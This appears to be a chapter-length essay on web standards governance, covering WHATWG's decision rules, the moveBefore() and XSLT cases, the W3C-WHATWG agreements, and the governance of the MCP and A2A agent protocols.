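WHATWG had also begun to write down how its editors make decisions. Van Kesteren wrote in *Working mode* that the biggest difference from 2004 was that changes now needed tests and support from implementers.

Some embarrassing failures contributed to this. WHATWG's *Improving interoperability* (2017) describes a 2007 change to how browsers write out the `pre` element, which holds preformatted text, as HTML code. Opera implemented it in 2012 and Mozilla in 2016, but Mozilla removed it after finding that it broke existing pages. Two implementers supported another change, to how scripts read attributes that contain web addresses, but nobody built it and WHATWG later reversed it.

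Under WHATWG's current rules, called its Working Mode, a new feature needs the support of at least two implementers. Ideally, they should want to build it soon, not merely think it reasonable. The change should come with tests that all the engines can run. Somebody must also file a bug for every browser that fails those tests, so that each engine's developers at least know about the change. Other contributors should review the text, for a week or more if the change is big.

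An implementer's support "is not binding in any way", so a company can back a feature and never build it. The rules on opposition are less clear. The Working Mode strongly recommends that no implementer have a serious objection, while WHATWG's contributor checklist calls for two interested implementers "and none opposed". Microsoft has a vote on the Steering Group, but the checklist has a line for bugs in Chromium, Gecko and WebKit and none for Edge, so Microsoft's browser no longer counts as a separate engine. A feature therefore needs support from two of the three engines and, if contributors take the checklist literally, no objection from the third.

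When contributors disagree, the editor chooses the option that seems most likely to win support from more than one engine maker. The editor has much less discretion than Hickson had, because the editor must now predict what browser makers will do. A workstream participant who thinks the prediction is wrong can appeal to the Steering Group. Its members judge appeals "in their capacity as implementers", so they are answering a question about their own plans.

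The *Workstream Policy* also allows appeals on broader grounds, including the scope and direction of the work. The objector must first try to settle the matter with the editor. While a formal objection is pending, the editor leaves the disputed text out of Review Drafts. The Steering Group then decides "in its sole discretion", and it can overrule or dismiss the editor. A blind user or web designer who loses an argument with the editor therefore has to persuade the browser makers on the Steering Group. The final appeal at W3C had gone to Berners-Lee, who did not work for a browser maker.

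The companies do not have to follow the standard even then. WHATWG accepts that they "can always override the editor by implementing something else", and regards such an override as a failure of communication that everyone should try to fix.

### Stages

The usual way to propose a feature is to describe it on the standard's page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss changes. Newcomers often could not tell whether any browser maker was interested. In March 2024, WHATWG added an optional procedure for larger proposals, loosely based on JavaScript's. Chris Wilson wrote it up in *Add Stages policy*, with van Kesteren, Roman and Denicola as co-authors (2024). WHATWG (2025) did not announce it on its blog until April 2025, so some accounts may date it from then.

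A proposal begins at stage 0, which requires nothing more than a description of the problem. It then moves up as follows, according to WHATWG:

1. Participants agree that the problem is worth solving, and at least one implementer wants to try out a solution.
2. The contributor has a draft, and participants agree on the general shape of the solution.
3. The text is complete, and at least two implementers support adding it to the standard.
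4. The editor has added it to the standard.

To advance a stage, a proposal needs the support of at least two implementers and no strong objection from any. Only the editors and people speaking for a browser engine may record that a proposal has advanced. They can also move it back if support disappears. By late April 2025, WHATWG had one proposal at stage 4, one at stage 3 and six at stages 1 and 2. It had accepted many others without using the stages.

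### How moveBefore() became part of the DOM

The first proposal to reach stage 4 was a small one that web developers had wanted for years. Suppose that a script moves a video player, which is an embedded page, to just above the footer:

```
page.insertBefore(player, footer);
page.moveBefore(player, footer);
```

The first line uses the old method. If the player is already on the page, the browser removes it and inserts it again, which reloads the embedded page and stops the video. The second line uses the new method, which moves the player without interrupting it.

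Dominic Farolino of the Chrome team proposed the idea on 14 February 2024, in *Atomic move operation for element reparenting & reordering*. Developers of React, Angular and htmx, popular tools for building web pages, supported it in the discussion. A commenter who worked on Microsoft Teams explained that Teams kept embedded apps at the end of the page and positioned them over where they were meant to appear. This stopped the apps from reloading but put them in the wrong order for screen readers. Microsoft contributed this useful evidence as a large web developer rather than as a browser maker.

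Engine developers shaped the design. Farolino's team had considered an attribute that web developers would put on embedded pages. Ryosuke Niwa, who works on WebKit, argued for a new DOM method instead, and van Kesteren suggested the name `moveBefore`. After a meeting at the end of March, the proposal moved to stage 1 as a method for all elements.

Farolino submitted the text for the standard in August. In the review, preserved on Farolino's GitHub page, van Kesteren wanted browsers to use a new kind of record to notify scripts of a move. Two other reviewers preferred the existing records for removing and inserting an element, since scripts already had to combine those. Van Kesteren was an editor of the DOM standard and could have insisted, but he gave way, and the text uses the existing records.

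Google also asked W3C's Technical Architecture Group for a review in July 2024 (W3C TAG, *DOM state-preserving move*, 2024). The group was satisfied "with concerns" and asked whether browsers could improve the old methods instead of adding another. Chromium's developers discussed this in a thread that Farolino started in November (*Intent to Ship*, 2024). Noam Rosenthal answered that they could not change all the old methods, and that changing only some would confuse people. Rick Byers added that many sites probably relied on the old behaviour by accident, for example by waiting for an embedded page to reload before using it. These are good reasons, and the people at Mozilla and Apple agreed with them. W3C's advice was not binding, and WHATWG did not follow it.

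By December the proposal had met every formal requirement. The checklist, as quoted by the GitHub user peasantman1 (2024), links to the positions of all three engine makers, the tests and a bug report for each engine.

Chrome released `moveBefore()` before the standard included it, which shows how loosely the standard and the browsers are connected. Three of the people who approve new features for Chromium had agreed to the release in November, two of them on condition that the text was in the standard first. Chrome 133 came out with the feature on 4 February 2025, and Edge followed two days later, according to Web Platform DX's *moveBefore()*. Three weeks after that, Farolino (2025) was still revising the text. Van Kesteren approved it at the end of the month or soon after, and asked whether the following Monday would be a good day to add it.

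Safari's users had to wait much longer. Apple's official position was supportive, but in January 2026 web developers were still asking for the feature on WebKit's page for the bug, *Implement atomic moveBefore() API*, where one had noted in December that Chrome and Firefox already had it. In April 2026, *Scaffold moveBefore() function* (Warlow, 2026) added WebKit's first code for the feature, which checked for errors but did not yet move anything. The two-implementer rule prevents one company from putting its own feature into the standard, but it does not ensure that the feature will work in every browser.

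### The objection to DOM 4.1

W3C lost one of its main advantages over WHATWG in December 2017, when WHATWG adopted its patent policy. According to W3C, partnership talks began that month. The talks had made little progress when W3C's Web Platform Working Group tried to advance DOM 4.1, its own version of the DOM standard, to Candidate Recommendation.

All four members of the Steering Group filed formal objections in April 2018. L. David Baron, who had been at the San Jose workshop in 2004, wrote Mozilla's, according to Lifehacker Australia. The fullest surviving text is Google's, which the GitHub user henceproved posted there as *Google Formal Objection to CR Transition of DOM4.1*. The working group had voted 14 to 12 to go ahead. Google pointed out that six people had argued against and only one in favour, a W3C manager from outside the group. The chairs justified going ahead by saying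 that W3C had already approved a charter that included the work.

Some of Google's complaints were about procedure, and a majority of only two is still valid. Its point about implementation was much harder to answer. Chrome followed WHATWG's DOM standard, which differed from W3C's on events, custom elements and several other points. Google wrote that Chrome would not implement W3C's DOM 4.1 and that it knew of no other engine that would. The available tests also checked browsers against WHATWG's text.

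W3C's process would not let DOM 4.1 advance beyond Candidate Recommendation without the engine makers' implementations, so they did not have to win the vote. After losing a vote in San Jose, they had spent years proving that they could manage without W3C. By 2018 both sides already knew that the engine makers could do so.

### The memorandum of 28 May 2019

W3C and WHATWG settled the matter in a memorandum of understanding signed on 28 May 2019 (W3C, 2019). In its news item, W3C wrote that having two rival versions of HTML and DOM was "generally harmful for the community". WHATWG would develop both standards, and W3C would endorse some of WHATWG's Review Drafts as Recommendations. The two organisations aimed to publish the same document with both logos on it.

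W3C dropped its plans for HTML 5.3 and DOM 4.1 and agreed to mark its earlier Recommendations as superseded once it had endorsed a Review Draft. It also stopped publishing separate versions of several smaller specifications that overlapped with WHATWG's. Other W3C standards that rely on HTML or DOM must now cite the Living Standard, and W3C changed its policy to allow this. That was a real concession, because W3C had argued for years that people need a fixed text to refer to.

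W3C kept the right to take part and to withhold its approval. It set up a new HTML Working Group to collect comments from users, developers and its own reviewers, and to raise them with WHATWG. If the group can't agree with WHATWG's editors, the memorandum lays out a long series of steps:

1. The working group explains the objection to the editors, and the editors' decision to the objector.
2. It takes the disagreement to the Steering Group.
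3. It looks for a way around the problem, such as a separate extension to HTML.
4. Either side, or the objector, may ask W3C's Technical Architecture Group for advice.
5. W3C's Director rules on the objection. If the Director rejects it, W3C endorses the draft. If the Director upholds it, W3C can go back to the Steering Group, decline to endorse that draft, or endorse it together with a companion document.
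6. If W3C's management and the Steering Group still can't agree, W3C may publish a Recommendation that differs from WHATWG's text, and WHATWG may end the agreement.

In 2014, Berners-Lee rejected Apple's objection to `longdesc`, and the attribute became a Recommendation. Under the memorandum, a ruling by the Director can delay or deny W3C's endorsement of HTML but can't change the text of the standard.

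W3C's right to publish a different text is also weaker than it looks, because the Creative Commons licence on WHATWG's drafts already lets anybody copy and change them. W3C agreed to use this right only as a last resort, and if it broke the rules on copying, it would lose its share of the copyright in later Review Drafts. A different version would probably also need new patent commitments for anything W3C added, if WHATWG's participants limit their licences to what WHATWG's own standards require.

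W3C kept one stricter requirement. WHATWG accepts a feature when two implementers intend to support it, while W3C requires two working implementations. A feature without them stays in the shared document, but W3C treats it as information and not as part of the standard. Under this rule, W3C would not treat a feature like `moveBefore()` as part of the standard while only Chromium had implemented it.

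Very little of the memorandum is legally binding. The plan for HTML and DOM is a "voluntary statement of intent", either side can leave with nine months' notice, and each side's liability for direct damages is capped at $1,000. If either organisation copies the other's standards without permission, the other can end the agreement, criticise the copying, or do both. The agreement depends on both organisations wanting to avoid another period with two versions of HTML.

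W3C's endorsements came slowly. WHATWG planned a Review Draft of each standard about every six months, and Watson (2019) announced that the HTML group would take every other draft of the DOM standard to Recommendation. The first, dated 18 June 2019, reached the Proposed Recommendation stage the following year. W3C's *Call for Review* invited comments until 25 June 2020, by which time the text was a year old. W3C accepted comments on the June 2020 draft, then still a Candidate Recommendation, until 6 July 2021. Browser makers had no reason to wait for W3C's endorsement, though the delay may not matter to a government that needs a fixed version to cite in a contract.

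### The 2021 update

Two years later, the two organisations extended the arrangement, and W3C transferred six more specifications to WHATWG with effect from 30 June 2021 (W3C, 2021). Most were additions to HTML, such as the rules that let a page tell the browser which files it will need soon. WHATWG would merge these into its main standards so that developers could read about an element and its behaviour in one place.

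The transfer of Web IDL was more important. Standards use this notation to describe the functions and objects available to scripts, and many of W3C's own working groups write their specifications in it. These groups now depend on WHATWG's editors to maintain it, and the editors promised to deal with problems the groups report.

The update also brought Fetch, WHATWG's standard for how browsers request files, under the same terms. W3C may endorse Fetch and Web IDL as Recommendations but does not have to. The 2019 memorandum, by contrast, set an expectation that W3C would endorse HTML and DOM every twelve months.

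WHATWG made one change that widened access to the discussion, though it did not affect the Steering Group. The patent policy had shut out people who could not sign the contributor agreement, either for themselves or for an employer. They could now ask for an invitation to take part.

### Whether W3C "ceded" HTML

W3C presented the settlement as a collaboration, but ZDNet's headline was *Browser vendors win war with W3C over HTML and DOM standards* (2019). The article quotes Laurie Voss, a web developer, who thought that W3C had merely acknowledged losing control of HTML "many years ago".

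"Ceded" is the right word for publication. W3C had its own HTML and DOM standards, with its own editors and plans for new versions, and it gave them up even though its members had narrowly supported DOM 4.1 and WHATWG's licence allowed it to keep copying. The word is misleading if it suggests that W3C also handed over control of what browsers do. Microsoft had ignored XHTML 1.0 when W3C was the only body publishing HTML, and W3C could not make browser makers support `longdesc` or DOM 4.1 either. Voss was closer to the truth about control, although W3C had never had much of it.

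The result did not worry Voss much, as long as the four companies remained "roughly equally powerful". Their power was already becoming less equal, because Microsoft was replacing its own engine with Google's. One reader commented that Microsoft might turn into Google's "yes-man", which would in effect give Google two of the four votes.

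## 2019 to 2026: what implementer control has done to the web

Microsoft released its Chromium-based Edge in January 2020, leaving three main browser engines: Google's Blink, Apple's WebKit and Mozilla's Gecko. Blink is part of Chromium, so Opera, Brave, Vivaldi and Samsung's browser use it, as do Chrome and Edge. Chrome alone accounts for well over half of the world's browser use. Safari is a distant second, and Firefox has a few percent.

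With fewer browser engines, WHATWG's two-implementer rule makes it easier to keep a feature out of the standard. When Microsoft had its own engine, three of the four engine makers had to refuse a feature to block it. Now two of the three are enough, or just one on a strict reading of WHATWG's checklist. Google can add a feature if either Apple or Mozilla agrees. Apple and Mozilla can also add one without Google, but most people's browsers would then lack it, so few web authors would use it.

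### How alike browsers have become

Web authors have gained a lot from engine makers' efforts to make browsers behave alike. The main project for this is Interop, which began as Compat 2021 and took its present name a year later, according to Willison's *Launching Interop 2026*. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla run it with Bocoup and Igalia, two web technology consultancies. As Mozilla's *Launching Interop 2026* explains, the six organizations collect proposals each year and choose a set that balances what web developers want against what the participants have the resources to do. They prefer features that Web Platform Tests, a shared collection of browser tests, already covers well.

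A browser's score is the share of the chosen tests that it passes. The overall Interop score is the share that every browser passes. The 2025 round covered 19 areas. They included the `details` element, which readers can open and close, and View Transitions, which animate the change from one page to the next (Microsoft, 2026). The overall score rose from 29% to 97% during the year, according to WebKit's *Interop 2025*. Mozilla's picture of the dashboard shows an overall score of 95%, with Chrome and Firefox at 99% each and Edge and Safari at 98%.

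The overall score can be lower than every browser's own score because the four browsers may fail different tests. If no two browsers failed the same test, 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 6% of the tests would fail in at least one browser, and the overall score would be 94%. If their failures overlapped as much as possible, it would be 98%. Both published figures are within that range.

This is a large improvement, but the score doesn't cover the whole web. The participants choose features that don't yet work everywhere, so the starting score is bound to be low, and they leave out features they don't intend to work on. The 2026 round began with similar gaps. An extended version of `attr()`, a styling function, passed about 94% of its tests in Chrome and Edge and about 11% in the other browsers, according to Bytes' *Interop 2026 browser scoreboard*. Apple planned to add it and three other missing features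 to Safari that year, and WebKit's *Announcing Interop 2026* put the four together at 20% of the total score.

It is hard to know how much credit WHATWG deserves for this. Interop also covers stylesheets and JavaScript, which other bodies standardise, and the companies could have run it while W3C still published its own HTML. A single text for HTML and the DOM must help, though, because when two texts disagree, it is unclear what a test should check. Google had made that point about W3C's DOM 4.1.

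### The removal of XSLT

XSLT (Extensible Stylesheet Language Transformations) is a W3C language from 1999 that turns XML into other formats, including HTML. It is one of the few parts of W3C's XML programme that all the main browsers adopted. A news feed, for example, is an XML file meant for software, and a person who opens it in a browser would normally see raw code. One line at the top of the file can fix that:

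```
<?xml-stylesheet type="text/xsl" href="feed.xsl"?>
```

The browser fetches `feed.xsl`, follows its rules and displays a readable page. Scripts can do the same thing through an interface called `XSLTProcessor`.

On 1 August 2025 Mason Freed of Google opened an issue in WHATWG's tracker asking whether to remove XSLT from browsers. Critics accused Google of using WHATWG as cover for a decision it had already made. Meyer replied in *No, Google Did Not Unilaterally Decide to Kill XSLT* (2025) that someone from Mozilla had raised the idea on a WHATWG call, and that members of the Mozilla and WebKit teams had then given it tentative support. Meyer seems right that Google did not act alone, but this didn't help people who relied on XSLT, because no major engine maker was keen to keep it.

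The strongest reason for removal was security. Chromium handled XSLT with libxslt, an old library written in C, where memory errors are easy to make and can let an attacker take over a program. In *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, Freed (2025) wrote that nobody had maintained the library for about six months of 2025 and that XSLT had been the source of several recent high-profile exploits. Such a flaw endangers even people whose usual sites don't use XSLT, because an attacker can put XSLT on a page of their own.

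Freed also acknowledged that removing XSLT would break sites. Chromium's developers usually consider removing a feature only when it appears in less than about 0.001% of page loads. The stylesheet line was near that level, but `XSLTProcessor` averaged about 0.05%, about fifty times the threshold. Freed estimated that about a quarter of the sites using XSLT would visibly break. A polyfill, a script that supplies a feature the browser lacks, would repair 82% of those, usually with one added line.

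As a rough estimate from these figures, if the broken sites get a typical share of traffic, about one page load in 8,000 would break without the polyfill, and about one in 44,000 if every site owner added it. The second figure is still about twice Chromium's usual limit, and it is optimistic because many old sites no longer have anyone to add the polyfill.

### Who objected, and what happened

WHATWG locked the first discussion after personal attacks. Protesters then filed new issues, and W3C's *Weekly github digest (HTML specs)* lists one titled "XSLT removal will break multiple government and regulatory sites across the world". In *Removing XSLT from the browser*, Tovey-Walsh (2025) expected the removal to break thousands of pages belonging to Saxonica, a maker of XSLT software, and thought the web was moving closer to a browser monoculture. Saxonica has a commercial interest in XSLT as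 well as pages that depend on it.

The most detailed objection came in March 2026. *Request to retain XSLT support due to telecom CPE architecture* (Kharichev, 2026) described routers and business systems that send only XML and rely on the browser to turn it into a usable control page. The company had built its systems this way since 2011. Many of the routers stay in use for 7 to 15 years, and the company cannot update them. Freed offered help by e-mail and suggested the polyfill or, where nobody could change the device, a browser extension that does the same job. The extension would probably work in an office with an IT department, but a person at home would first have to learn why the router's page had stopped working.

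Several people asked why browsers could not build in the polyfill, since old pages would then keep working and browsers could still drop the risky C code. Firefox already displays PDF files with a built-in script. Chris Harrelson, who helps approve changes to Chromium, answered that this was much harder than it seemed "for lots of technical reasons", but did not list them. That unexplained answer is the weakest part of the case for removal, because a built-in polyfill would have addressed the security concern and most of the objections.

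None of the objections stopped the plan. By October 2025 WHATWG had moved the removal of XSLT to stage 3, the last before a change enters the standard. In *Warn for XSLT usage*, Van Kesteren, who had argued in 2007 that compatibility would keep the web readable for decades, asked for WebKit to start warning developers. On 29 October Chromium's approvers agreed to Freed's plan, on condition that Google switch XSLT off early in test versions of Chrome to find broken sites. On the form for the plan, Freed entered "Negative" for the views of web developers, and the entry for a review by W3C's Technical Architecture Group was "None".

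Chrome 158 switched XSLT off on 17 November 2026, the date Freed had proposed thirteen months earlier. Newswire's *Chrome 158 drops XSLT, New Zealand sitemaps show raw code* (2026), an AI-written article, describes a check of 50 well-known New Zealand websites. The check found readable sitemaps (files that list a site's pages for search engines) on 36 of them. Nine of those sitemaps used XSLT and now appeared in Chrome as raw code. Search engines could still read them, so the harm was cosmetic. The check did not cover systems like Kharichev's, where a person needs the page to do something.

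Individual websites and managed company computers can keep XSLT in Chrome until 17 August 2027. Microsoft planned to switch it off in Edge one version after Chrome, in December 2026, and to end its temporary exemption in version 176, the same version as Google (Windows Forum, *Microsoft Edge Retires Native XSLT*, 2026). Microsoft could keep the code in its own copy of Chromium, but would then have to maintain it alone.

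In August 2026, WHATWG likewise added a warning about XSLT to the DOM standard. A draft began, "Avoid using XSLT. Its implementation in engines has fallen decades behind". In the review, Freed (2026) defended this by noting that browsers had only ever supported version 1.0, although W3C had finished version 3.0 in 2017. That is true, but the engine makers themselves had declined to adopt the later versions. One of Meyer's readers called this bad stewardship.

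Removing XSLT is still defensible, because few pages use it, a safer browser helps every user, and the 2007 ranking puts users above authors. But people who depended on XSLT could not make the engine makers prove that the balance was right. Meyer described how Google might disable a feature for a small share of users, wait for bug reports, and restore it if too much broke. The reader who complained of bad stewardship pointed out that this method is flawed because hardly anyone files a bug report when a twenty-year-old page stops working.

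### Web Environment Integrity

Google had backed down two years earlier over a proposal of its own. In spring 2023 its engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, a way for a website to check that a visitor was using a genuine device and unmodified software. It would have worked like this:

1. A script on the page asks the browser for a token.
2. The browser passes the request to an "attester", usually part of the operating system, which checks the device and its software.
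3. The attester signs the token so that nobody can alter it unnoticed.
4. The website's server checks the signature and decides whether to trust the visitor.

According to 9to5Google, Google wanted to help sites detect bots, stolen accounts and cheating in online games, among other uses. Many sites already tried to do this by fingerprinting, or collecting enough details about a device to recognise it. Google hoped tokens would work better and reveal less about the visitor.

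Critics worried more about visitors who would fail the check. A site could turn away anyone whose attester did not certify their browser, perhaps because the browser was new, modified or running on an unusual system. That would give the attesters, including Google on Android phones, some power over which browsers people could use. Mozilla opposed the proposal, and many others compared it to DRM for websites.

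Google first responded by limiting who could comment on the project's page, and public development stopped, according to *Google bins integrity API* (2023), a Register story copied on timesnews.netlify.app. On 2 November 2023 Google withdrew the proposal and said it would remove the code from Chromium. Its Android team then tested a narrower version for web content inside Android apps, where Google didn't need other browser makers to agree.

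Google most likely withdrew the proposal because of public criticism, and said that it had "heard your feedback". No standards body stopped it. The engineers had discussed the idea in a W3C community group but had not yet written a specification, so other implementers had nothing to accept or reject. The two-implementer rule would have kept the feature out of WHATWG's standards, but Chrome could still have released it, as it did with `moveBefore()` before that method was in the DOM standard.

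The decision to pursue Web Environment Integrity was also much easier for Google to reverse than the one on XSLT. No websites depended on Web Environment Integrity yet, and dropping it saved Google work, whereas keeping XSLT would have meant years of maintenance. Google also lacked the other engine makers' support. When all three agree, as they did on XSLT, critics have no rival browser to recommend.

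Apple had already shipped a similar scheme, Private Access Tokens. *Google Abandons Web Environment Integrity API* (2023) quotes Thomas Claburn, who considered it less worrying because Safari's market share was far lower than Chrome's. A site that admitted only Safari users would lose most of its visitors, but a site might accept losing the visitors who don't use Chrome.

A Chromium developer who signed as Rick defended the way the proposal had ended. Rick argued that Chromium's process was meant to be "safe to fail", and that public debate and experiments were the only way to balance conflicting goals. The withdrawal partly supports this, since people saw the plan early enough to fight it. But it was up to Google whether to listen, and the company had restricted comments before it withdrew the proposal.

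### Who has to explain a decision

A person who loses an argument over a standard has a stronger right to an explanation at W3C than at WHATWG. W3C used to send most unresolved formal objections to Berners-Lee, its Director, but in 2023 it transferred them to councils. *A W3C council must give reasons* (Robertson, 2026) compares the two bodies' rules on appeals. Robertson, who had earlier chosen W3C for an employer to sponsor, disclosed that the article favours W3C's process.

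Under W3C's rules, anyone can file a formal objection, whether or not they belong to a member organisation. Staff try to settle it first. If they can't, they must send a report to a council within 90 days of registering the objection. The council consists of W3C's chief executive or a staff delegate, the Advisory Board and the Technical Architecture Group. W3C's members elect most of the people on those two bodies. The council has no deadline to decide, but if it takes more than 45 days, its chair must report the delay to the members' representatives. The council must give written reasons for its decision.

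Council members may work for companies with an interest in the outcome. W3C (2023) considered excluding them but decided against it, reasoning that removing anyone with a hint of bias would probably remove everyone with expertise. It preferred a large group in which biases might balance out. W3C also reported that members with a strong stake in the early, experimental councils had been careful not to steer the others, though this is its assessment of its own procedure and outsiders have little means of checking it.

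Robertson counted ten finished councils, one of which upheld an objection, and W3C's list as of July 2026 matches that count. That objection concerned a plan to declare obsolete the Vibration API standard, which lets a web page make a phone vibrate. The council ruled 278 days after W3C registered the objection. In five other cases, a council overruled the objectors. In three more, everyone eligible to serve either accepted the staff's recommendation or gave up their seat, so no full council had to deliberate. In the tenth case, the council delegated the decision to the chief executive. Robertson found that W3C's rules do not require a delegate to give reasons, but the chief executive gave them.

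WHATWG's Steering Group must decide an appeal but does not have to explain its decision. This fits the 2017 policy, which leaves the outcome to the group's "sole discretion". However, anyone can put a request to the group by filing a public issue, and the WHATWG page where they file it also records the group's decisions. Robertson also notes that editors must respond to substantive issues, so an objector may get reasons well before an appeal.

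The difference matters less for HTML than for W3C's other standards. The 2019 memorandum still gives W3C's Director, not a council, the last word within W3C on whether to endorse WHATWG's text, so the duty to give reasons may not apply to that decision. Winning at W3C also has limited effects. The Vibration API ruling kept a label off a document, but it could not have stopped an engine maker from removing the feature. Written reasons would still have been useful in the XSLT dispute, where nobody had to explain in detail why browsers could not include the polyfill.

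### Who pays for a feature

Engine makers have a good answer to complaints about their power. A standards body approves a feature once, but an engine maker has to build it, test it, fix its security flaws and keep it working with everything added later. Maintaining old features also leaves less time for new ones. When people mocked Google for saying it lacked the resources to maintain XSLT, Meyer replied that Google has trillions of dollars but the Chrome team does not, and that the team can work only with the staff it has.

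That is a fair defence of the engineers, but a less convincing one of Google, which sets the team's budget and gains a great deal from Chrome's position. The same is true of Apple. Mozilla is much smaller and can more plausibly say it is short of money.

Outsiders can also file issues, write tests and contribute code to all three engines, and Igalia and Bocoup help choose Interop's features without owning an engine. Outsiders produced much of the evidence for `moveBefore()` and did most of the work on MathML. But the engine makers still decide what to accept. On Chromium's mailing list, one participant asked whether XSLT could return if somebody solved the security problem, perhaps by rewriting the code in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors. Freed answered that this was "not our current plan".

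## 2024 to 2026: AI developers write the agent protocols

AI developers started their protocols for agents outside the formal standards bodies, whereas browser makers first asked W3C to extend HTML and left after losing a poll. An agent is an AI system that takes actions for somebody, such as searching a company's files or booking a flight. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect AI applications to tools and data. Google released the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in 2025 to let agents delegate work to one another. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) now hosts both.

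### A search through MCP

A language model only produces text, so the application around it has to run a program to look something up and return the result. Before MCP, developers wrote a separate adapter for each pair of application and tool, so ten applications and 100 tools could need 10 × 100 = 1,000 adapters. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool has to support it once, for a total of 10 + 100 = 110 implementations. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review written mostly by Microsoft staff, describes MCP's practical value as replacing those adapters.

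Under MCP, a program called a server offers the tools. Suppose a company runs one with a tool named `search_docs`, an example adapted from the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*. A search would go like this:

1. The application asks the server which tools it has.
2. The server returns a list. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs that the tool accepts.
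3. The application shows the list to the model. When a user asks about the documentation, the model picks `search_docs` and writes a query.
4. The application sends the call to the server.
5. The server runs the search and returns the text it found, which the application passes to the model.

The call in step 4 is a short message, shown here without some of its technical details:

```
{
  "method": "tools/call",
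  "params": {
    "name": "search_docs",
    "arguments": { "query": "reset a password" }
  }
}
```

The application sits between the model and the server, so it can ask the user for permission or refuse to make the call, but MCP does not specify when it should do either. Xiong and colleagues point out that an agent can learn how to use a tool from its description, but the description doesn't guarantee that using the tool is authorised or safe. They add that servers written by the community vary in quality.

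In the version of 28 July 2026, each request carries everything a server needs to process it. Previously, an application first had to set up a connection, and the server could give it a session number to include in every later request. Large services run many copies of a server, and a request failed if it reached a copy that did not recognise the session. The new version also makes it easier to develop features as optional extensions with their own version numbers, so a developer who only needs basic tool calls can ignore the rest.

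The Agentic AI Foundation described this version as a break with the earlier standard. WHATWG has mostly avoided such changes in HTML.

### A booking through A2A

A2A is for cases where the program at the other end is also an agent. A search takes a moment, but a delegated job may take hours and raise questions along the way. Suppose a company's planning agent needs twelve hotel rooms and a hotel chain has a booking agent. The hotel chain publishes an "Agent Card", a file that describes what its agent can do and how to contact it. Part of the card might look like this:

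```
{
  "name": "Harbour Hotels booking agent",
  "skills": [
    {
      "id": "book-rooms",
      "description": "Finds and books rooms for groups"
    }
  ]
}
```

The exchange could then run as follows:

1. The planning agent reads the card and sends a request for twelve rooms on two nights in May.
2. The booking agent opens a task, reports that it has started, and sends updates while the planning agent gets on with other work.
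3. It finds only eleven rooms and asks whether two guests can share. The planning agent answers, or passes the question to a person.
4. The booking agent returns a confirmation and marks the task as complete.

Neither agent has to show the other its instructions, tools or plans. Xiong and colleagues think this makes A2A attractive to companies that want to cooperate without opening up their systems, but also makes failures harder to diagnose and liability harder to assign. A2A specifies the format of the hotel's confirmation, and a false confirmation would have the same format as a true one.

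The project released version 1.0 on 12 March 2026. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, it works over three existing ways for programs to exchange messages, so companies can keep their current gateways and identity systems.

### From company projects to a foundation

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) had no formal governance for its first eight months. The project introduced it in July 2025, explaining that its existing processes had suited a small team and were reaching their limits. Anyone could now propose a change in writing. The author would find a sponsor among the project's maintainers and take the proposal through draft, review and implementation. The project borrowed this procedure from the programming languages Python and Rust. The procedure had no equivalent of W3C's review by member organisations.

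On 9 December 2025 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software such as the Linux kernel, launched the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) with three projects. Anthropic contributed MCP, the payments company Block contributed an agent called goose, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Legally, AAIF is a directed fund within the Linux Foundation, according to CDO Magazine.

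Google first gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, and AAIF accepted it in August 2026. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reported that more than 150 organisations backed the protocol and that Google, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft had built it into their cloud services. The cloud integrations are better evidence of adoption, because backing a protocol takes little effort. The project also presented the move to AAIF as protection from control by a single vendor.

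AAIF had 199 member organisations in June 2026, according to Nalley's slide presentation *The foundation for agentic AI interoperability*. On 22 October the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced that it had 305. W3C had nearly 400 members in 2003, nine years after it began. AAIF's new members included Ant Group, the Royal Bank of Canada and the Gates Foundation, and its 18 new associates included Mozilla and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). AAIF now hosts ten projects, according to its *Projects* page.

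### What the board decides

Eight companies joined the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) as platinum members, its highest tier, when it was founded: Anthropic, AWS, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their representatives form the core of the governing board. David Nalley of AWS chairs the board, a job AAIF described as helping to set priorities and keeping governance neutral.

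The Agentic AI Foundation's board sets its overall direction and has appointed a Technical Committee. The committee, the foundation's chief technology officer and the maintainers of existing projects all have a say in which projects the foundation accepts. The foundation reported that in the first months, the members were still discussing which decisions belonged to the board and which to the committee.

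Under MCP's rules, the board has no vote on what goes into the protocol and cannot overrule its maintainers. A platinum member that wants a new feature has to persuade the maintainers like anyone else, although the board presumably has some influence through the foundation's budget. Only changes to the rules themselves require outside approval, which comes from LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company that MCP legally belongs to.

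### Who decides what goes into MCP

The current rules of the Model Context Protocol project keep the three levels of maintainers introduced in 2025. Maintainers run parts of the project, such as the software kits for developers. Core Maintainers steer the specification and can overrule the Maintainers by majority vote. Two Lead Maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the Core Maintainers. The project calls this top role "Benevolent Dictator for Life", a phrase used by programmers.

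All these positions belong to individuals, not to their employers, and have no time limit. The Lead Maintainers are David Soria Parra, who works at Anthropic, and Den Delimarsky. The other Core Maintainers are Peter Alexander, Paul Carleton, Nick Cooper, Clare Liguori, Caitie McCaffrey and Kurtis Van Gent. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026), Cooper works at OpenAI, Liguori at AWS and McCaffrey at Microsoft.

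Only the Lead Maintainers can propose a change to the governance rules. They must put it in writing and allow at least five days for comments, and then two thirds of all the Core Maintainers must approve it. There are eight Core Maintainers, including the Lead Maintainers, so six must vote in favour and three can block the change.

The Core Maintainers therefore cannot start a vote to reduce the Lead Maintainers' powers. The Lead Maintainers could also replace some of the voters before a vote they expected to lose, though this would probably drive other companies away.

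WHATWG's arrangement since 2017 differs on almost every point:

| | WHATWG | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the top seats | Four companies that develop browser engines | Eight individuals |
| When a representative changes jobs | The company keeps the seat | The person keeps the seat |
| Who admits new members | Existing members, unanimously | The Lead Maintainers |
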